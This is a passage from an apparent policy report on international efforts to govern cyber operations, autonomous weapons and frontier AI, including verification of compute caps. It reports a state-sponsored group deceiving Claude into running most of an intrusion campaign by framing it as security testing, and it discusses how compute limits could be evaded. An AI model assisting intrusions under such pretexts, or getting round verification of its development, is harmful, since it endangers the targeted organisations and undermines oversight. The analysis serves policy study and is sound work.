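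China publicly called the accusation a fabrication. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials had come close to admitting the intrusions at a private meeting in Geneva in December 2024, and that American participants understood them as a warning over Taiwan.

Volt Typhoon did not clearly violate the UN norm, because it had broken into the infrastructure without damaging it. The United States also has reason to avoid a clear ban on such intrusions. In 2019 *The New York Times* reported that American cyber forces had placed code inside Russia's electricity grid as a warning to Moscow.

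Such access could make a crisis more dangerous. It is useful only until the defender finds it, so a government that fears discovery may want to use it early, much as a general with vulnerable missiles may want to fire first. A defender who finds an intruder in the power grid during a confrontation cannot tell whether an attack is about to begin. The two governments could lower that risk by agreeing not to enter certain systems, but neither could easily check that the other had left.

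### Intrusions run by AI

Until recently a state needed skilled people for every serious intrusion. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model Claude to try to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The hackers had told the model it was helping with legitimate security tests. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and people stepped in for only a few decisions in each operation. The attempts succeeded in a few cases, and the model's output sometimes included passwords that did not work. China rejected the accusation.

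If those percentages are right, the same staff could run five to ten times as many operations. Less skilled attackers benefit too. In February 2026 Amazon described a Russian-speaking criminal, with no known link to a government, who used commercial AI tools to break into more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries. He usually gave up on well-defended targets.

At the UN session in July, delegates voiced concern that AI finds software flaws automatically, speeds up attacks and helps countries and groups with few resources, according to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* (2026). The Dutch delegate also warned that states increasingly hide behind supposedly independent hackers. Cheap AI would make these states' denials more believable, because an operation that once suggested government involvement could now be the work of a few people.

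AI may help investigators when hackers leave a record with the company that provides it. Anthropic could study the attack because the hackers had used its service, and their record there gave a private company a view of a foreign intelligence operation that few governments would have had. Hackers can avoid leaving such a record by running a freely downloadable model on their own computers. Without one, a state that received a warning through the AI incident channel agreed in September 2026 would still have to decide whether to believe it.

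### Whether the norms changed anyone's conduct

The public record contains no clear case of a state giving up a cyber operation because of the eleven norms, though such a case would be hard to find because governments do not announce attacks they have cancelled. Russia attacked Ukraine's power supply after endorsing the norms. On the day it invaded in February 2022, it disabled a satellite network, cutting off users across Europe. Other governments, including the American one, have kept the option of conducting cyber operations themselves.

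The UN norms have made it easier for states to make accusations together. In July 2021 the United States, the European Union, NATO and several other countries jointly criticised China over the hacking of Microsoft's email software, and the EU cited the norms in its statement. China now makes public accusations too. In April 2025 its police named three people they accused of carrying out cyberattacks on the Asian Winter Games for the US National Security Agency. Public blame has not visibly deterred China or the United States, but it gives allies a shared basis for sanctions.

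States have also held back from the worst attacks. No cyber operation has blacked out a large American or Chinese city, though both countries probably have some of the means to do it. Fear of retaliation explains this at least as well as the norms do, since nuclear powers have mostly avoided conventional attacks on each other too. The norms offer less protection to countries that cannot retaliate. This is why small states such as Kiribati, whose capital depends on a single undersea cable, have been among the most insistent that the new UN forum put the norms into practice.

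## Talks on autonomous weapons and military AI, 2014–2026

Smaller states have also led the push for binding rules on autonomous weapons, which identify, select and attack targets without a person intervening. Governments have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary bombs and booby traps. In November 2026 the treaty's 128 parties agreed to draft an instrument on autonomous weapons, but put off deciding whether it would be binding.

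### What the definition covers

Some autonomous weapons are decades old. Guns on warships fire by themselves at incoming missiles, and the Israeli Harpy drone circles until it detects a radar, then dives into it. AI widens the range of possible targets, because software can now recognise a truck or a person on camera.

The Geneva talks do not cover every military use of AI. Decision-support software sorts intelligence and proposes targets, but an officer orders the attack. AI could also help run a nuclear command system, where the main fear is that a false alarm leads to a launch.

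On 4 September 2026 the treaty's Group of Governmental Experts, which is open to all the parties, agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons for the first time. The definition covers "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" that can find, choose and attack a target, causing loss of life, without an operator intervening. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), required the parts to be "functionally integrated".

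In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari doubts the chairman's assurance that the two phrases mean the same thing. In a modern network, one sensor may spot a tank, a computer elsewhere may confirm it and a distant battery may fire. The next attack may use a different sensor and battery. Under the new wording, a weapon's parts cannot always be listed in advance, and they may include equipment that is not itself a weapon.

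### Consensus and the draft text

The CCW decides by consensus, like the working group on biological weapons. If each of the 128 parties had an independent 99 percent chance of accepting a text, the chance that all of them would accept it would be only 28 percent. States' decisions are not independent, since they bargain and follow their allies, but the rule lets a determined minority block a text.

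Supporters of a treaty, including the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026), point out that the CCW's parties agreed to ban blinding laser weapons in 1995, before their use became widespread. The United States, Russia and China all joined the ban. But blinding lasers were easier to give up than autonomous weapons, because they offered armies little that ordinary weapons did not, and the ban still allowed lasers for measuring distance and guiding bombs. Like Nixon's renunciation of germ weapons, the ban is weak evidence that states would give up a technology their generals want.

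The expert group first met in 2017, and in 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles. Under these principles, humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and people remain responsible for using them. States should also review the legality of new weapons, guard them against hacking and avoid hampering peaceful technology. The principles do not specify how much control a person must have over an attack. The group later agreed that states should limit the types of target and the duration and scope of operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

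After Russia invaded Ukraine, the parties spent much of their time on procedure. In November 2023 Russia delayed adoption of the rules of procedure for more than a day, and the parties' annual meeting had to do its work informally. Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls*, by a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, calls the meeting "bitter and shambolic". The meeting still gave the experts a mandate, until the end of 2026, to formulate "elements of an instrument" by consensus. The mandate left open whether the instrument would be a treaty. In November 2025 the annual meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will.

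The Dutch chairman, Robert in den Bosch, nevertheless got the delegates to work on a single text. His draft of December 2025 had two tiers. It prohibited weapons that soldiers could not use lawfully, including any whose effects they could not anticipate and limit as humanitarian law requires. All other autonomous weapons would need "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which the draft broke down into practical measures:

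- Commanders would limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a weapon could carry out by itself.
- The weapon could not significantly change its own mission, for example by learning during use, unless a person intervened.
- Its users could switch it off in time, or it would disable or destroy itself.
- It would operate only within a defined perimeter and against military objects.

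These measures are more useful than the general phrase. Suppose an officer launches a drone that will search for vehicles for six hours. The law requires the officer to weigh the expected military gain against the expected harm to civilians, but the officer cannot know who will be on the road in the fifth hour. The officer can predict the harm much better if the drone searches one field for ten minutes.

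### The last day in September and the Review Conference

The draft became weaker before the experts adopted it. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), an Indian news agency's account of a *Washington Post* investigation, reports that American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text on the final day, after the UN had switched off its cameras and outside observers had left. They removed requirements that the weapons work predictably and reliably, that users consider ethics, and that people review AI-identified targets before an attack. Human Rights Watch noted that the final version also dropped references to the design and development of the weapons. The final version still requires human control and judgement.

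The wording on reliability had been in dispute for months. A Reaching Critical Will report on informal talks in January records complaints that it was already missing from the December draft, so negotiators must have restored it before the United States and Russia had it removed. Smaller delegations still had reason to feel caught off guard. Tan (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a report by China's state news agency on the same investigation, reports that each of the two powers brought about ten lawyers and that the revisions came too fast for smaller teams to follow.

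By then the United States was also revising its own rules. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update within 90 days, but the government had not published it by late September. Tan adds that several provisions of the 2023 directive resemble those that disappeared from the UN text. American diplomats may therefore have been trying to keep the UN text from limiting what the new directive could say, though nobody has published evidence of that motive.

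The Review Conference opened on 16 November, and Russia promptly delayed it by disputing observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Support for negotiations had grown quickly. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries ready to negotiate from the chairman's draft, and a year later Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted more than 70. During the conference, Stop Killer Robots used a looser test and counted 98 countries that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

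The conference ended in the early hours of 21 November after overnight talks, according to Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that supporters did not get their mandate because major military powers, including the United States and Russia, opposed it. The experts will instead "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and the parties will then decide whether to make it a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

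Switzerland, which chaired the conference, called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a treaty. The experts' task is more ambitious than before, because they must now write an instrument and not only its elements. But a state that dislikes the result can still block it in 2028. Delegates also have little reason to make concessions over a sentence when they do not know whether it will bind them.

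### What the three powers want

At a preparatory meeting in September, Russia's delegate said there was no convincing argument for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own methods of human control, according to the machine transcript in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians. The United States favours voluntary norms. It asked for more sessions, technical subgroups and voluntary exchanges about how states apply the law, which its delegate called a confidence-building measure. Like the Trump administration, the Biden administration opposed a treaty and preferred a non-binding text.

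Both governments maintain that existing law is enough. It does apply, because an army may not attack civilians with any weapon. But it was written for people who make decisions at the time of an attack, and it does not specify how long beforehand a person may make the last decision. Austria, Mexico, Brazil and others want a protocol to settle this. They add that machines cannot be held responsible, and Austria warned in September that separate national interpretations could undermine the law. The strongest objection is that a treaty might bind careful states while others cheat.

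China's position sounds closer to that of the treaty's supporters than it is. In April 2018 its delegates called for a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on their development. A Chinese working paper of 2022 then divided autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon has five features:

- It is lethal.
- It acts without any human control throughout its task.
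- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills indiscriminately.
- It can learn by itself and extend its abilities beyond what people expect.

If a weapon must have all five features, as the paper implies, the ban would cover almost no weapon an army would want. A drone with a working off switch would not be covered. Indiscriminate weapons are already illegal, and few commanders would buy a weapon they could not stop. China can therefore support a ban without giving up any weapon it is likely to build. In September 2026 its delegate asked only for a "mutually acceptable" mandate and did not say whether that should include negotiating a treaty.

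The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so its votes show how isolated the opponents are. In December 2024 it adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. The United States voted in favour, while Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against. The resolution led to two days of informal consultations in New York in May 2025. On 1 December 2025 the Assembly adopted another resolution by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. It called on the CCW's parties to complete the elements of an instrument with a view to negotiations. This time the United States joined Russia in voting against, and China abstained, as it had on the first such resolution in 2023.

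These resolutions are not binding, and voting for one does not commit a state to signing a treaty. The American reversal is still informative, because the text contained nothing stricter than a request to finish work the United States was already taking part in.

### The Political Declaration and the REAIM summits

Other governments sought smaller commitments on military AI as a whole. The Netherlands and South Korea held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in February 2023. The United States presented its own Political Declaration there and revised it that November. The declaration is not binding and bans nothing, but states that endorse it promise to review the legality of military AI, test it, train the people who use it, have senior officials oversee the riskiest uses, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

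| Text | Endorsed by | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM, The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 states | Yes | Yes | No |
| Political Declaration, November 2023 | 58 by late 2024 | Yes | No | No |
| REAIM, Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 states | Yes | No | No |
| REAIM, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 attending | No | No | No |

The hosts left Russia out of the summit in The Hague because of the war in Ukraine. China endorsed the text there, which did little more than call for responsible use and further discussion. China also attended the Seoul summit but declined to endorse the more detailed "Blueprint for Action". In A Coruña, Spain, the United States joined China, the other leading developer of AI, in declining to endorse the summit's 20 principles, which Britain, France, Germany and other middle-sized powers supported. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben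 Brekelmans, said there that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma.

In the first version of its declaration, the United States promised human control over every action critical to decisions about nuclear use. It dropped the promise from the revised version. The Seoul blueprint restored it, but China did not endorse the blueprint. Two months later, Xi Jinping agreed with President Joe Biden that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This commitment was narrower than the one in the blueprint, so China had not accepted the same terms it declined in Seoul. But China was evidently willing to discuss the subject with the United States, and it had less reason to sign a text that the United States and its allies had largely written.

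### How two wars changed the incentives

While diplomats discussed definitions, radio jamming gave armies in Ukraine a practical reason to remove the operator from the last part of an attack. Most small attack drones depend on a radio link, which both sides jam. With AI guidance, the operator can mark a target on the screen and let the drone follow it for the final few hundred metres after the signal fails.

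Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. Each hit would then take fewer than two drones on average, instead of five to ten. The figures come from a war in which both armies adapt constantly, so the advantage may shrink. But an army that gave up such guidance while its enemy kept it would need several times as many drones for the same result. Jamming has raised the payoff for racing in the repeated game and lowered it for restraint.

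Most of these drones probably fall outside the Geneva definition, because a person still picks the target. Automating that choice would be a small step. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian drone, the V2U, that could find and select targets on its own. It ran on a commercial processor from the American company Nvidia.

In the Middle East, AI has mainly sped up the choice of targets. The Israeli magazine *+972* reported in April 2024 that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes spent only about 20 seconds checking a name. Its sources said about 10 percent of the names were wrong. The Israeli army denied that it used AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for comparing intelligence. IANS, citing the *Post*, reported that the American military used an Anthropic chatbot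 to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 war with Iran.

People approve the attacks, so software of this kind is not an autonomous weapon, but it may affect more lives than the drones do. In September, the United States and Russia removed the clause on reviewing targets identified by AI, one of the few parts of the text that dealt with such software.

The wars have given supporters of a treaty more evidence of harm and made their case more urgent. The main powers and several smaller ones have also gained experience with weapons they no longer regard as hypothetical, a stage that blinding lasers never reached.

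### Why nobody can easily verify human control

Inspecting a drone from the outside would not show whether it complied with a treaty requiring a person to approve every attack. A typical attack drone carries a camera, a processor, a radio and a warhead. When a pilot is in control, the camera sends video to the pilot, who chooses the target. In autonomous mode, software on the processor chooses the target from the same video. The drone looks the same in both modes and can switch between them in flight.

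Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases in June 2025 shows how hard it can be to distinguish remotely piloted weapons from autonomous ones. Ukrainian agents smuggled 117 drones into Russia in trucks, and pilots controlled them remotely. Ukraine's security service said that some drones lost their signal and used AI to complete the mission along a planned route. An inspector who examined one of the drones beforehand could not have known whether a person would be controlling it when it struck.

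Inspecting a drone's software would help only until the next update. An army could show inspectors a version that waits for a pilot's approval, then replace it the same afternoon. Cold War inspectors who counted missile silos did not have this problem, because nobody could build a silo overnight. Reading the code would also reveal how the drone recognises its targets, and therefore how to fool it. The trade-off between transparency and security is almost as severe as it is for cyber weapons.

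The diplomats know about updates but have not agreed on what to do about them. In September the American and French delegates each listed legal reviews of modified systems among the questions the experts had not settled. Under the December draft, each state would review its own weapons and investigate its own incidents, without outside inspectors, and could share its practices with other states voluntarily.

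Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists who support a ban, proposed a partial solution in 2013. After every attack, the weapon would store a sealed record of what the operator saw and ordered. The army would send a treaty body a hash, which is a short code computed from the record. The hash would reveal nothing about the record's contents, but any later change to the record would produce a different hash. If another state complained about an attack, inspectors could ask for that one record and check that nobody had altered it since.

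The method would stop a government from rewriting its records after a scandal, but not from creating false records or leaving some attacks out. To catch an omission, inspectors would need independent evidence of an attack that the army had not recorded. In a war with thousands of drone attacks a day, they would have trouble matching wreckage to records.

Even an accurate record of an approval shows only that someone pressed a button. An officer who spends 20 seconds on each of 1,000 targets can approve them all in less than six hours. Spending ten minutes on each would take 167 hours, which about 21 officers working eight-hour shifts could do in a day. A large military could assign that many reviewers, so careful human review is compatible with a fast campaign. But an outsider who knows only that the military struck 1,000 targets in a day cannot tell how carefully anyone reviewed them. States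 could more easily verify limits on the number or location of large armed drones, but doing so would not reveal who chose a target.

### Whether large forums helped

At the Geneva talks, the United States, Russia and China all accepted a common definition of autonomous weapons and the principle that these weapons require human control and judgement, which they had not done on their own. The experts did this in 30 days of formal meetings over three years, during the war in Ukraine. The American delegate called the definition an advance that had "long eluded us". If the powers ever negotiate limits, they can start from this definition, as Gorbachev's diplomats started from the definitions agreed in the 1970s.

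The forum also let Washington and Moscow cooperate against strict rules on autonomous weapons, which neither wanted, even though they disagreed about Ukraine and much else in 2026. The consensus rule let them weaken a text that most other governments supported. Rivals can share an interest in keeping a weapon, as well as the interest in avoiding an unwanted war that Schelling and Halperin described.

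It is harder to show that the forum delayed an agreement between the powers themselves. They have held no known separate negotiations on autonomous weapons for the Geneva talks to displace, and China's abstentions and narrow definition suggest that it was in no hurry to reach an agreement. More meetings may not help either. The UN has added yet another forum, on military uses of AI in general (Vestner and Cleobury, *AI in the Military Domain*, 2026).

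The delay has mostly affected the states that want a treaty. Campaigners frustrated with the CCW's consensus rule have twice left that forum, which led to bans on anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither. The landmine ban still led many other countries to destroy their stocks, but in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it because they feared a Russian attack. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the main powers would face the same pressure and be harder to verify.

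The threat to move the talks out of the CCW may still be the supporters' best leverage. Russia, India and South Korea argued in September that the talks should stay there, and Russia called work in other forums counterproductive. If the experts fail in 2028, the General Assembly could open treaty negotiations by a majority vote, and no single government could block it.

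## Proposals to pause or cap frontier AI and how compliance could be checked, 2023–2026

The Geneva talks concern how armies use AI. Since 2023, researchers, campaigners and AI company staff have proposed limiting how capable AI becomes, whoever uses it. Some proposals would pause the training of the most powerful models, and others would cap the scale of training. The United States and China have not agreed to either.

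### From a six-month pause to a ban on superintelligence

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose one if the companies refused. No leading laboratory announced a pause, and Musk launched his own AI company that July. Compliance would have been difficult to check, because OpenAI had not disclosed how much compute it had used to train GPT-4.

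In October 2023 President Joe Biden responded by ordering companies to notify the US government of any training run above 10^26 operations, but Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

In October 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. (The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.) The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Unlike the pause proposed in 2023, the ban had no minimum length and no obvious end.

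The following month, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) outlined a treaty for such a ban in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. The United States and China would lead a coalition and both sit on its executive council. Members would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. Members would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

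People could keep using existing models, but the cap is low enough to forbid training some of them again, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations. Scher and colleagues concede that governments lack the will to sign such a treaty, and suggest working towards one in stages, starting with confidence-building measures.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed the next large appeal, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". This request was more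 modest than the 2023 letter's because it left open whether anyone should use the tools, but many of the signatories would have to do any slowing down themselves.

### Bills to slow American companies

By autumn 2026 campaigners were concentrating on legislation. On 16 September Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and allied groups urged Senate leaders to let the government set binding safety standards for advanced AI. The Future of Life Institute also signed, although the letter did not ask for a pause. In October *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) calls the draft much weaker than a bill already under discussion and argues that it might make a dangerous model harder to block. If Hashim is right, Amodei's signature in July is weak evidence of what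 his company would accept in law.

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Two Democrats and a Republican in the House of Representatives published an outline on 19 November that promised emergency powers to stop dangerous models (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A discussion draft followed in early December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the draft would let CAISI, a federal office that evaluates AI, impose on companies "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into building models. CAISI could also set minimum levels of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Most of the measures would not take effect for 18 months.

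A rival bill from Senator Adam Schiff would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. This would do little to slow automated research, because companies can do that research with models they never release.

California's SB 27, introduced on 8 December, deals with this internal use directly. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who advised one of the bill's co-sponsors, explain in *Analyzing SB 27* that it would cap the share of compute that the largest developers may spend on frontier research. It would also bar a developer from using a model to automate that research for a set period after changing the model. Because the cap applies to a share of compute, it may not stop a company from doubling its research by doubling its chips.

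None of these bills is law, and none would bind China. They still matter for negotiations with Beijing, because a president needs the power to order American companies to slow down to credibly promise that they will.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a form of restraint that needs no treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they argued that a state about to build superintelligence would endanger its rivals whether it kept or lost control of the system. The rivals would therefore try to stop it, first by hacking the training run and, if that failed, by attacking data centres. Knowing this, no state would try to build superintelligence first. They called the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's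 mutual assured destruction, and thought it already described the great powers' position.

In the repeated game, a credible threat of sabotage reduces what a state can gain by racing, without the need for inspectors. But a state must know that its rival is close to a decisive advance before it can act, so sabotage depends on detection as much as a treaty does. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas AI improves gradually and the decisive step might be an algorithm in a company's private files. A government that is unsure how close its rival is may therefore strike early.

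Sabotage may also fail. The Stuxnet code, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran later enriched more uranium than before. An AI developer can keep copies of a model in several places. Bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could also start a war.

The MIRI draft also ultimately relies on force, since coalition members could disrupt a forbidden project if diplomacy and sanctions failed. Its advantage is that the parties would have agreed beforehand on what counted as a violation. Without such an agreement, each side has to guess what the other will tolerate, so rivals have a reason to talk even if they rely on sabotage.

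### What a compute cap allows

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that only four specify a cap. The four are MIRI's proposal, a plan for a "pause button" by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre (2023).

To see what a cap means in practice, take a run of 10^26 operations, the level in Biden's order. Suppose each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 percent of an H100's theoretical maximum. The run takes 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days. A developer who wants to finish in 90 days therefore needs

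10^26 / (4 × 10^14 × 90 × 86,400) ≈ 32,000 chips.

The same calculation shows how far apart the four proposals are.

| Proposal | Training banned above | Chips for a 90-day run at the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | 10^24 operations | 320 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | 3,200 |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 | 320,000 |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 | 320,000 |

A cluster of 32,000 chips is no longer exceptional. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, so the run needs about one in 630. If every chip matched the one in the example, the 1.12 million that the research group Epoch AI attributes to China could finish the run in two and a half days. Developers seldom publish the size of their runs, but Epoch AI estimated that Musk's company used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train its Grok 4 model in 2025. A cap of 10^26 would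 therefore be lower than what at least one company has already used.

### Counting and finding the chips

Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) divides verification into three tasks: locating compute, showing that known compute is not being used for a large training run, and showing that tests of a model are authentic.

The first task would begin with a register of chips. ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of those chips, and three firms produce the memory they need. Inspectors could therefore record each new chip at a small number of factories and follow it to a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would work today, but no international register exists.

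Chips already sold are harder to trace. Epoch AI has identified the companies that own 15.7 million of the 20.2 million. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that closer work would trace many of the rest and leave roughly a million unaccounted for, enough for about 30 simultaneous runs like the one in the example. Even a manufacturer can lose track of its chips. In December 2026 members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips diverted to China through the company Megaspeed. Huang said he had been unaware of the diversion, according to Hashim and colleagues.

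Inspectors would then have to confirm that registered chips are where their owners say. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes three ways to do this. The first, inspection by video link, is relatively established. A newer idea is to require owners to send back randomly chosen chips at short notice, which a smuggler could not do. The third method measures how quickly a chip answers a message from a trusted server. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres of cable away. A slow answer does not prove that the chip is farther away, because the network may be congested. The chip also needs a secret key that nobody can copy, or another machine could answer for it.

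The paper recommends using these methods to enforce American export controls and treats that enforcement as a trial for later AI agreements. The trial would test the technology but provide little evidence of whether China would accept the same checks under a treaty.

Finding unregistered data centres depends mostly on their heat. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. One program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all the smaller ones. The table shows how Koopmanschap and Barten describe the appearance of each size of site, and how long each would need for two training runs.

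| Chips at the site | Appearance from outside | Time for 10^24 operations | Time for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Difficult to hide | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 10,000 | Unusually large cooling plant | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| 1,000 | Cooling like a hospital's or hotel's | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100 | Fits in a 12-metre container | 9.5 months | 79 years |

Satellites can therefore help enforce a cap of 10^26 operations, because a single site too small to recognise in their images would need years to exceed it. They are nearly useless for a cap of 10^24, which a site that looks like a hotel could exceed in little more than a month. This explains MIRI's strict rule on unmonitored chips. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations.

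These judgements assume that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten write that a state that disguised its cooling and power supply might conceal a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. There is little public evidence on this, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect more than outside researchers can.

### Checking what the chips do

Even when inspectors know where the chips are, they still have to find out what the chips are computing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as possible now because it needs no new technology. But visits take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The paper also cites a finding that the strictest kind of audit, which includes taking sample chips apart and watching continuously for deception, is "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

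Training records could fill the gaps between visits. Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training, and under one design they would give inspectors a hash of each copy, the kind of short code that Gubrud and Altmann proposed for records of drone attacks. Inspectors would later choose a segment of the run, repeat the computation and check that it turned one saved copy into the next. If a developer falsified 5 percent of the segments, repeating 60 chosen at random would give inspectors about a 95 percent chance of catching at least one.

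This test shows that declared training took place as described, but not that the developer declared everything. A data centre with 100,000 chips could complete a run of 10^26 operations in 8 percent of its working time over a year, so a rough account of chip use would not reveal an undeclared run of that size.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents a design for closing that gap. A device on the cable between the data centre and the outside world would hash and time-stamp all traffic. If inspectors had doubts, the operator would have to show that its declared work produced exactly that traffic. Neither side would need to trust processors made by the other. The design does not determine which work a treaty should allow, or whether the declared work complies.

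Chips could also keep their own records, or stop working unless they regularly received a new licence. Engineers have proposed several such mechanisms, but Scher and colleagues expect that inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the chips. That access would again pit transparency against security, and severely, because a trained model is a file that a dishonest inspector might steal. Koopmanschap and Barten are confident that known sites can be monitored, but they consider only the engineering and not how the United States and China would check each other.

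Technical checks would still miss a new algorithm, so MIRI's draft also relies on information from researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. Governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. Defectors exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme, but only after the Soviet Union had been violating the Convention for well over a decade. An AI project might need only months.

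### How a cap weakens

The number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability has fallen by about a factor of three each year. If that continues, an equally capable model would need 10,700 chips after one year, 3,600 after two and 1,200 after three, instead of the 32,000 in the example. Satellites can recognise a site with 32,000 chips, but one with 1,200 would look like a hotel. A single discovery can speed up this decline. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2.

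A developer could also spread training over many sites, using methods that need less communication between chips. The 32,000 chips would fit into 32 sites of 1,000 chips, each hard to recognise from above. But more sites would give investigators more chances to find one. If they had an independent 5 percent chance of finding each site, they would have an 81 percent chance of finding at least one.

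The third weakness is that compute also improves a model after its initial training, when developers train it further on particular skills or let it reason for longer before answering. MIRI's draft has a separate cap of 10^23 operations for the further training. Longer reasoning is harder to cap because it looks like ordinary use. Suppose a model has 100 billion active parameters, the adjustable numbers it uses for each step. Producing one token, a word or part of a word, takes about two operations per parameter. Over 90 days, the 10^26 operations in the example would produce 5 × 10^14 tokens, enough to keep about 1.3 million copies of the model writing 50 tokens a second. Chips are less efficient at running models than at training them, but even a tenth of that output would keep about 130,000 copies running. If the copies were good at AI research, a country could advance quickly without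 doing any forbidden training runs.

The proposals address these problems in two ways. *Keep the Future Human* would let an international agency lower the cap as algorithms improve, but each reduction would bring smaller sites under the rules, which inspectors struggle to find. MIRI would also ban the research that makes the cap obsolete. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds that states might want to prohibit work on decentralised training because it threatens the verification system. A research ban would keep the cap effective for longer, but it would require policing what scientists study and publish.

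The 1972 interim agreement lost its value in a similar way, as each permitted missile came to carry more warheads. Compute caps may lose theirs faster, because a better algorithm can spread in a day, while the superpowers took years to design and deploy new missiles.

### Limiting capability instead
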